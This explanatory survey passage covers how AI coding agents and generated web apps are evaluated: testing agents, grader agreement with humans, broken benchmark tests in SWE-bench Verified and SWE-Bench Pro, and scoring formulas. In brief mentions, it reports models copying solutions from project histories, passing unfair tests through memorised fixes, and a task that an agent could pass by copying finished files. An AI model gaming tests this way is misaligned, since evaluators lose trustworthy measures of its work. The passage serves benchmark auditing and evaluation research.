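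Much of the gap still seems real, judging from the records of the agents' work. Agents typed two different values into the same field of the original application in at most 17% of attempts. Trying different values is a basic way to learn how a result depends on its input. An agent can copy a window after seeing it once, but it has to use a calculator several times to learn how it rounds. In fewer than half of the attempts, the agent restarted its own program and looked at it after the last change to the code.

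## Testing agents that operate the finished program

A testing agent can operate both of the bicycle shop's booking pages, which a simple script can't do. The agent looks at the running program, decides what to press or type, looks at the result, and continues until it can judge whether the program meets a requirement. It can check that no two customers can book the same hour by filling in the form on one page and clicking through the calendar on the other. It can also accept either page's way of preventing double bookings.

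A testing agent makes mistakes of its own. It may miss a button, give up too early or misread a result, so researchers check its verdicts against human ones.

Testing agents come in two main designs. Some work through a checklist of requirements and try each one in the program. Others explore the program without a checklist, and a separate judge later compares the record of their exploration with the requirements.

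### Working through a checklist

*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AppEvalPilot, a testing agent that uses a checklist. AppEvalPilot is part of RealDevWorld, a framework that also includes a benchmark of 194 requests for complete applications. Half the requests are for websites and other ways of presenting content, and the rest are for data tools, analyses and games.

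A model turns each request into 15 to 20 test cases, such as checking that a visitor can download a résumé. AppEvalPilot then reads the screen through screenshots and the accessibility tree, and writes short pieces of code to move the mouse and type. For each case, it reports its evidence and a result of pass, fail or "uncertain", which counts as a fail in the score.

The tester's instructions settle many doubtful cases in advance. If the expected result doesn't appear after an action, the tester must conclude that the function is missing, so a misplaced click leads to a false reject. The tester may also assume that similar links work once it has tried one of them, which can produce false accepts.

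Bian and colleagues compared AppEvalPilot with people on 49 of the tasks, using programs built by Lovable, a commercial service that generates applications. Three professional testers judged each program, and a senior expert reviewed their work. AppEvalPilot's verdicts on individual test cases were 92% accurate, although the paper's conclusion gives up to 87%. The 92% covers only test cases that AppEvalPilot had written, so requirements it failed to test did not affect the figure.

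The human testers also designed their own checks for every feature in the request. AppEvalPilot's feature scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is better evidence because the testers decided what to test.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the 49 applications without operating them. When it reviewed the source code, its scores deviated from the human scores 2.79 times as much as AppEvalPilot's did. When it reviewed screenshots, they deviated 3.34 times as much. The comparison favours operating the program, but it probably overstates the weakness of code review, because the code reviewer was instructed to aim for "minimal assessment scores" and a feature needed more than 75 points out of 100 to pass. A more neutral prompt might have brought its scores closer to the human ones.

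### Exploring first and scoring later

A tester given a checklist focuses on the listed features and may miss other faults. In WebCraftBench's four-stage evaluation, Liu and colleagues therefore hide the requirements from the agent that explores the application.

In the first stage, instrumentation, a tool adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript code. The counter goes up each time the statement runs. The tool failed on 7 of 6,273 applications, and the benchmark graded those 7 without counters.

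An agent that can't see the source code then explores the application in a browser for up to 100 steps. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try. For example, if the cancellation code for a booking page hasn't run, the model might suggest making a booking and cancelling it.

The third stage condenses the record. Software strips scripts and styling from each saved page and replaces clock times with a placeholder. It then treats identical pages as a single state, so a page doesn't appear twice only because the time on it changed. The result is a map of states, connected by the actions that lead from one to another.

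A judge sees the requirements, an average of 13.8 per application, only in the last stage. It searches the map and saved pages to decide whether the application meets each requirement, and it must cite evidence from the record for every decision. The benchmark scores appearance and usability separately.

In a trial on 360 applications, coverage feedback raised the median share of functions that ran slightly, from 91.9% to 94.3%. The number of applications below 90% fell from 139 to 99, but the number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. Liu and colleagues found that the applications below 70% usually had faults that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the opening page.

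Coverage can't reveal code that the building agent never wrote. If a booking page has no check for double bookings, no unexecuted code will prompt the explorer to try a double booking. The judge will also fail a working function that the explorer never tried, because it may credit only functions that the record shows working.

To compare the benchmark with human preferences, Liu and colleagues used 197 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair answered the same request, and a person had voted for one of them. Six other people reviewed the votes and corrected some. WebCraftBench scored each application separately, and its higher score went to the human favourite in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement rose with the gap between the two scores:

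| Score gap, in standardized units | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

Most disagreements therefore involved applications that the benchmark rated nearly equal. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps, the only disagreement was over a Sudoku game. One version had a polished page but crashed when the player entered the game, and the other looked sparse but worked. WebCraftBench rated the working version higher, but the human rater preferred the one that crashed.

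The vote doesn't show the rater's reason. The rater may have cared more about appearance, or may never have started the game. WebCraftBench was right about which program works, but this pair counts as an error in the agreement figure.

### Why agreement with people varies so much

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *WebDevJudge*. They took 654 pairs of web applications from a public collection of user votes and had experts relabel them using a detailed list of requirements for each request. The best model, GPT-4.1, saw the code and a screenshot of each application and agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs. Human judges agreed on 84.6%. A testing agent that used UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialized in operating screens, agreed on only 60.6%.

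| Grader | Question | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppEvalPilot | Does this test case pass? | Test cases for 49 applications | 92% |
| WebCraftBench | Which application is better? | 197 pairs | 85.3% |
| GPT-4.1, from code and screenshots | Which is better, or is it a tie? | 654 pairs | 70.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 as a testing agent | Which is better, or is it a tie? | 654 pairs | 60.6% |

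These percentages measure different things. Human graders marked about 65% of AppEvalPilot's test cases as passed, so a grader that passed everything would have been right about 65% of the time. In WebDevJudge, a grader that always gave the most common answer would have been right 42% of the time. The experts also called 109 of the pairs a tie, so a grader that always picked a winner could not have scored above 83.3%.

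Models also judge better when they see two applications side by side. GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 60.9% when it scored each application separately, and the average drop across models was more than 8 percentage points. The testing agent also scored applications separately, so its 60.6% should be compared with GPT-4.1's 60.9%. By that comparison, operating the applications gave the agent no clear advantage. Li and colleagues attribute its weak result to errors that accumulate as it plans, tests and summarizes.

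WebCraftBench also scores applications separately, though, and it reached 85.3%. Its human votes included no ties, which probably explains some of that. Newer models probably explain more, since WebCraftBench used Claude Opus 4.8, which came out long after GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5. AppEvalPilot dates from 2025, like those two older models, so its high figure is due more to an easier question.

### Finding defects without a list

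*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives testing agents a harder task. The agent receives only the user's request and the finished application, and must decide what to test and then test it. The researchers used Lovable to generate 100 applications and kept revising them until they contained enough defects. People wrote a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed.

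The benchmark measures precision (the share of reported defects that are real) and recall (the share of real defects that the agent finds), and combines them in an F1 score. GPT-5.1 had the best F1 score, at only 26.4%. It found a third of the defects, and about three quarters of its reports were false alarms.

Deciding what to test caused much of the difficulty. No model's checklist covered more than 66% of the human one, and the models missed unstated rules, such as a ban on double-booking a meeting room, more often than features named in the request. When Kong and colleagues gave the agents the human checklist, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33.3% to 63.4%. This helps explain why AppEvalPilot looked so accurate when it and the human testers used the same test cases.

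The agents also made mistakes while testing. They reported slow-updating pages as broken, and they tended to pass a feature when they saw no explicit sign of a fault.

*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 102 applications with subtler bugs. The tester receives notes from the development side and writes browser scripts as it explores. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding an average of 42.6% of an application's known bugs. GPT-5.5 found 39.4% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 only 17.6%, so findings about testing agents can go out of date within one model generation.

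The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 test the applications with only a mouse and keyboard, and then review the code without running it:

| Method | Known bugs found | Reports that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Browser scripts | 42.6% | 38.3% |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Code review only | 35.9% | 10.6% |

Code review found more of the known bugs than testing with a mouse and keyboard did, but nearly nine in ten of its reports matched no known bug. Some of these unmatched reports may describe real bugs that the annotators missed, but Hong and colleagues attribute most of them to speculation about faults that never appear when the program runs.

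A tester can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.4 gave a failing verdict to 94% of the faulty applications but found less than a fifth of their bugs. The published rates imply that 79 of the 102 applications had known bugs, so a tester that rejected every application would have been right 77.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 76.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 83.3%. An application's pass or fail verdict is therefore poor evidence that the tester identified what was wrong.

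### A broken program or a clumsy tester

If a testing agent tries to click Add on a to-do list and no task appears, the button may be broken or the agent may have clicked beside it. The program looks the same in both cases.

Li and colleagues measured this problem with 502 test cases for which they knew whether the feature worked. The false-accept rates below follow from their published figures for precision, recall and accuracy:

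| Tester | False rejects among working features | False accepts among faulty or missing features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 30% | 19% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 10% | 44% | 75.1% |

The two testers have the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. The agent that operates the page often fails to complete a task and attributes the failure to the page. The model that reads the code finds lines that look relevant and treats them as working. Li and colleagues combined the testers by accepting an interactive feature if either one accepted it. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts from 65.0% to 66.2% in a related test. The gain is small, perhaps because the rule keeps both testers' false accepts.

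*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) also reports more false rejects than false accepts. Its testing agent judged all 20 checks on broken applications correctly, but wrongly failed 5 of 20 checks on working ones. The paper calls these errors safe because, in its system, they only trigger an unnecessary round of repairs. In a benchmark, the same error rate would take a quarter of the marks away from a perfect program.

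Some of these errors are easy to reduce. In *WebUIProof* (2026), the tester's labels on 100 samples agreed with human labels at least about 80% of the time. Agreement rose when the researchers raised the tester's limit from 5 actions to 10 and then 15, because fewer tests ended before the tester had finished.

Other errors come from the test or from the agent's reasoning. Bian and colleagues describe a gallery of research papers where "Read more" opened a paper's details. The test case required clicking the title, so AppEvalPilot marked a working feature as failed. AppEvalPilot also correctly counted three songs in a playlist, but then accepted the list as having between 10 and 15.

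### Evidence, repetition and a different judge

Many graders now require evidence for each verdict. The instructions in *LiveEvalBench* (2026) require concrete items, such as an observed change in the application, for both passes and fails. This makes it harder for a tester to invent a result and lets people audit the verdict later. Requiring evidence works better for passes than for fails. In a to-do app, a screenshot of a new task is good evidence that the Add button works, but a screenshot of an unchanged list doesn't rule out that the tester missed the button, so the record would also have to show where the click landed.

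Repeating the judgement removes some random errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades spreadsheets built by agents, ran its judge three times on each of 218 examples with known answers. Individual verdicts were wrong 1.8% of the time, and a majority vote would have been wrong on 0.5% of the examples. The examples had unambiguous answers, so the judge would probably do worse on ordinary work.

A vote can't correct an error that happens on every attempt. If a slider is too fine for the agent to move, the agent will fail all three times. WebCraftBench judges usability five times, but all five judgements use the same record, so they can't recover anything the explorer missed unless the harness repeats the exploration too.

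When a judge compares two applications, it helps to repeat the comparison in the opposite order. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers for 16.7% of pairs when they swapped the applications, despite instructions to ignore the order.

Scoring the same records with a second judge can show whether the results depend on one model's preferences. Liu and colleagues did this by replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The order stayed the same in 130 of the 136 pairs formed by the benchmark's 17 models. Claude Opus 4.8 had judged its own applications along with the others, but it dropped only from sixth place to seventh under the new judge, so there is little sign that it had favoured itself.

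The scores themselves changed much more. The average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, so scores from different judges are hardly comparable. The experiment reused the original exploration, so it didn't test whether a different explorer would have found different faults.

### Playing games

Games are especially hard for testing agents because the game keeps running while the agent decides what to do. When AppEvalPilot tested a space shooter, the scene had changed by the time the agent chose an action. Kong and colleagues left games out of WebTestBench for this reason.

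*PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tester for games and desktop applications. Its benchmark draws on 43 existing ones, and models have to write central parts of the code, such as a game's main loop. In one version of Flappy Bird, written by GPT-4o-mini, the bird flies straight through the pipes and the game never ends. The program reports no error, and because the pipes appear at random positions, a fixed test can't easily cover every case.

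The testing agent, PlayTester, plays a game using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and looks for broken rules. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes the unit tests and PlayTester can then play that program from start to finish without finding a logical error. On the Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.6% when the code only had to execute correctly, and 9.9% when the program also had to pass PlayTester.

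Peng and colleagues then used PlayTester's findings to guide repairs, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for playable programs to 20.3%. Because PlayTester also graded the results, some of the gain may come from fixing only the faults it notices. Human players or a different testing agent could check how much of the gain is real.

A slow tester may also lose a game that works correctly. Timing the inputs by the game's steps, as Whisker does for Scratch, would help, but only if the harness can control the game's clock.

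### How people check the judge

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent model, GPT-6-Astra, as the judge. Agents rebuild 28 websites and 26 Android apps after using the originals. Unlike the scripts in RecreationBench, the judge sees only the screen and finds its own way through each rebuilt program. It tests 1,446 hidden requirements in total and gives full, half, quarter or no credit for each. Software checks that the judge cites screenshots. If a requirement involves saved data, full credit requires evidence from before the data is changed, after it is changed, and after a reload or restart.

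Four experts reviewed 20 samples of the judge's work and considered more than 95% of its judgements correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each sample was a single judgement, all 20 must have been correct, and a judge with an error rate of almost 14% would still get all 20 right one time in 20. The experts also saw the judge's answers, and people tend to agree with an answer they are shown more often than they would reach it independently.

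*EvoWeb* (2026) shows how much the method of checking matters. Engineers graded 300 tests that a browser agent had run, without seeing its verdicts. The agent's screenshots were enough to grade 261 of the tests, and the engineers agreed with the agent on 95.0% of those. They had to inspect the live application for the other 39, where agreement fell to 38.5%.

Those 39 were probably the hardest tests, so the low figure doesn't apply to the rest, and overall agreement was still about 88%. But people who look only at the agent's screenshots will miss anything the agent never displayed, such as a feature in a menu it didn't open.

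## Tests that reject correct programs or accept faulty ones

Scripted tests need the same scrutiny as testing agents. A script is usually more consistent than an agent, but if it contains a wrong expectation or lacks an important check, it gives the same wrong result every time.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let *p* be the share of submitted programs that are correct. Let *r* be the false reject rate, the share of correct programs that fail the tests, and *a* the false accept rate, the share of faulty programs that pass. The observed pass rate is then

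*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, and the tests reject 20% of correct programs (*r*) and accept 10% of faulty ones (*a*). The tests fail 12 of the correct programs and pass the other 48, along with 4 of the 40 faulty ones. The observed pass rate is therefore 52%, eight percentage points below the true share of correct programs.

Rejecting correct programs lowers a model's score, and accepting faulty ones raises it. If tests reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of faulty ones, the two errors cancel out when a third of the programs are correct. A model that is right less often than that gets a score that is too high, and a model that is right more often gets one that is too low. A perfect model would score only 80%. False rejects therefore matter more as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time loses 19 points to false rejects and gains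 only half a point from false accepts.

If both rates are the same for every model, the better model still comes out ahead, though a real lead of 10 points shrinks to 7. The order can change when the rates differ:

| Model | Correct programs | False reject rate | False accept rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 52.0% |
| B | 55% | 5% | 10% | 56.8% |

Model B might have the lower false reject rate because it tends to pick the function names that the tests use, perhaps after training on the original code. Running the benchmark again wouldn't correct the ranking, because the same tests would produce the same errors.

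### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of problems that developers have already fixed in 12 Python projects. The agent submits a patch, a set of code changes, and the developers' tests grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. The rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

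That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the original solution, such as the function name in the pyreverse task. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

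One of those 26 comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its developers fixed three problems with one function at the same time. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could have caused most of the remaining failures.

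Models do sometimes pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowledge like this lowers a model's false reject rate, as with model B. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the original fixes.

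### SWE-Bench Pro and the extra space

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and later in 2026 audited that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers assessed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

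The audit sorts the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details, such as a function name, that the task doesn't mention | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | The task omits a requirement that the tests check and an agent couldn't reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature | False accept |
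| Misleading prompt | The task points towards behaviour that the tests contradict | False reject |

The table-of-contents task, where one extra space decides the verdict, is a clear case of a misleading prompt:

```
example in the task:   " | Chapter 1 | 1"
expected by the tests: "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose them as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Even the engineers' figure may be too low, because they never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that checks too little produces few failures.

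A smaller audit supports this suspicion. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. One task is to let users of the forum software NodeBB register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature.

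The same audit found a test that requires a bug. In the program flipt, the "is not one of" check wrongly behaved like "is one of". The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the check should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The developers later fixed the bug, but SWE-Bench Pro kept the earlier tests. Running the tests on the reference solution wouldn't expose the faulty test, because the reference solution has the same bug.

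### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the 80.3% figure for Claude Fable 5. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible pass rate would be about 70%.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are not known to be broken, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, there are 482 such tasks, so at least 105 passes came from broken ones. Both minimums assume that the model solved every task not known to be broken. If it solved 90% of them, it passed more than half of the broken tasks by either count.

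Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. By the agents' count, they were the main fault in about 30 tasks, so even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults. By the engineers' count, the figures are 69 and at least 36. An agent can pass a strict test by guessing the expected function name from the project's conventions, remembering the original fix, or finding it in the project's history.

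The 80.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the described work the model can do. The true figure could be higher if unfair tests caused most of its failures, or lower if many passes came from lenient tests and memory. Leads of a few points are even harder to interpret, because something other than skill may decide the result on 200 or more tasks. Rescoring the models on only the unflagged tasks would remove many of the false rejects but leave any lenient tests that the filter missed.

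Changing the benchmark can change the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from project histories. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so more accurate verdicts may explain only part of the change.

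### Using models to find faulty tasks

Human review is slow and doesn't catch everything. Terminal-Bench 2 tasks received an average of three hours of human review each. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor, then a fellow at a company that makes an auditing tool, later asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how well each task's tests covered its instructions. The model gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. Of those ratings, jonathanpgabor confirmed ten, rejected two and lacked the expertise to judge three.

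In one of the confirmed cases, the agent must recover lost changes to a website from the project's version history and merge them into the current version. The tests compare only file contents, and copies of the finished files are in another folder, so an agent could pass by copying them without merging anything. In one of the false alarms, Claude flagged the tests for accepting a 90% success rate, although the instructions had set that threshold.

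Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, with 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, reads a task's instructions, environment and tests, and must cite a file as evidence for each fault. It reported major faults, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks. The rate for coding benchmarks was lower than for most others, at 14.1% of 5,041 tasks.

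To see how reliable such reports are, the researchers compared the auditor's findings with faults that others had already identified in three benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2, they used 21 faults that the maintainers had corrected independently. The figures in brackets include partial matches.

| Benchmark | Known faults | Known faults found | Findings that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
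| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% (81.0%) | 58.3% (70.8%) |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |

The auditor missed up to about a third of the known faults, and roughly half of its findings matched none of them exactly. The lists of known faults are incomplete, so some unmatched findings were still correct. Wang and colleagues checked 11 further findings for Terminal-Bench 2 by hand and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

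These error rates may not carry over to the large survey, so the 25.7% is best treated as a rough estimate. The comparisons used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and for Terminal-Bench 2 the auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks. In the survey it had only the task files, which reveal fewer faults.

Removing the tasks with reported faults raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Scores would rise if the removed tasks were broken, but also if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones. Until the auditors' error rates fall, it seems safer to have them flag tasks for people to check than to let them delete tasks.

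### Faulty programs that pass

The obvious way to reduce false accepts is to test programs on more inputs. HumanEval, which has short functions and few tests, was an early benchmark to be extended this way. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which has a language model write new inputs for each problem and then generates many variations of them. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), this gave HumanEval 81 times as many tests and lowered models' pass rates by an average of 13.6% to 15.3%.

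Most of the new tests were redundant. A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests caught faulty programs about as well. That version has only about 1.7 times as many tests as the original HumanEval, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than their number.

Programming contests pose harder problems, and their tests had worse gaps. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes CodeContests, a collection of such problems. Its developers made new tests by varying existing inputs and dropped problems that still had too few tests, which cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

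A program that gives the right answers too slowly fails in a programming contest. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are correct but too slow for the original human-written tests. It also reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong.

Those two percentages are shares of passing programs, so they differ from the false accept rate *a*, which is a share of faulty programs. In the earlier example, *a* was 10%, and 4 of the 52 passing programs were faulty, or about 8%. If only 10 of 100 programs were correct, the same tests would pass 8 correct programs and 9 faulty ones, so 53% of the passing programs would be faulty. APPS's tests may therefore catch a large majority of faulty programs and still give a figure like 60%, if most of the submissions were wrong. This is a particular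 problem in training, where a model often attempts problems it can rarely solve.

He and colleagues give an example of a fault that random tests tend to miss. A program has to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive solution walks the path separately for each node. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, most nodes are about a dozen steps from the root, so the walks take around a million steps in total. If the tree is a single chain, they take about five billion.

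To find such inputs, the researchers have a language model describe several flawed solutions, list cases where they would fail, and write a program that generates those cases. They then run up to eight human-written solutions on the inputs to get the expected results. They keep a result only if it comes from two solutions that agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

He and colleagues checked the new tests against the verdicts of the original contest sites. The share of accepted programs that were correct was on average about 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and the share of correct programs that were accepted was also about 11 points higher. The second gain was possible because they were comparing different suites, and a new suite can leave out wrong expected results that an old one contained. Adding tests to an existing suite can't produce that gain.

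This approach is hard to use for changes to a large software project, which usually come with one reference solution instead of eight and have no simple input format. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a more laborious method from the company Cognition. Each task's author first tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to find faulty programs that the tests accept. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the tests are too strict. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for other ways to cheat the tests.

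For complex tasks, a language model can also adapt the tests to the candidate program, for example by changing a function name. Correct solutions to a task like the pyreverse one would then pass. But the model might make the tests so lenient that a faulty program passes too.

Lu and colleagues say all this reduced errors by 81% compared with other benchmarks, but in one place they use that figure for false accepts alone and in another for both kinds of error together. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

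### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can fix the problem and still be unwelcome, for instance because it duplicates code the project already has. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the developers' original patches, without knowing which patches came from people.

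The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treats this rate as the baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores based on the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

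The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for the developers' work could be between about 54% and 80%. The adjusted score for the model that scored 34% could therefore be between 43% and 63%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty in the baseline. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

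The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they were ordinary false accepts. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly passed these on behaviour, and the maintainers rejected them for code quality. GPT-5 did much worse than Anthropic's models on code quality, so whether a benchmark counts it can affect how models compare.

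METR also looked for false rejects. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch in only one task. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in dozens of tasks. OpenAI had picked the tasks that o3 struggled with, and it asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad for other reasons. METR's sample is also small enough to be compatible with a false-reject rate of up to 18%.

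FrontierCode, the benchmark from Lu and colleagues, grades patches partly by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the first version's 150 tasks and decided which requirements were blockers. They would refuse a patch that failed a blocker, so it scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score across all the criteria. Runtime tests check the patch's behaviour, and other checks test whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as they should, and whether the patch changes only what it needs to. A language model reviews style and design.

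One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. Using the function for the whole message was a blocking requirement, because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text could separate the first line from the rest.

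Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, so if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A runtime test can check this, but a test for a bug the request doesn't mention closely resembles the SymPy tests that OpenAI called unfair. Such a test is fair if an agent could have inferred the requirement from the request and the code, but reasonable engineers will sometimes disagree about whether it could.

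Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%. Because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, this score is not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

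## Turning test results into a score

FrontierCode combines blockers with weighted criteria, but many benchmarks use simpler formulas. The choice of formula can change which model ranks first, even if every test result is correct.

### Three formulas

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks. Task *i* has *T<sub>i</sub>* tests, and the candidate passes *k<sub>i</sub>* of them. Most benchmarks of this kind report one or more of these scores:

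all-pass rate = (number of tasks where *k<sub>i</sub>* = *T<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*

test pass rate = (*k*<sub>1</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>/*T*<sub>2</sub> + … + *k<sub>N</sub>*/*T<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

threshold score = (number of tasks where *k<sub>i</sub>*/*T<sub>i</sub>* is at least *t*) / *N*

ProgramBench uses all three, with *t* set at 95%.

The formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A passes 100%, 100%, 40% and 20% of the tests on four tasks, and model B passes 97%, 96%, 95% and 90%. A wins on all-pass rate, 50% to 0%. B wins on test pass rate, 94.5% to 65%, and on the 95% threshold, 75% to 50%. Someone who wants finished programs and will never look at the code should prefer A, but a programmer who plans to fix the last few faults by hand should probably prefer B.

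The test pass rate gives every task equal weight. A benchmark could instead divide all the passed tests by all the tests, but then tasks with larger suites would count more. ProgramBench's largest suite has 14,645 of its 248,853 tests, so that one task would account for 5.9% of the score instead of 0.5%.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models for ProgramBench's release in May 2026. These are six of them:

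| Model | All tests passed | At least 95% passed | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

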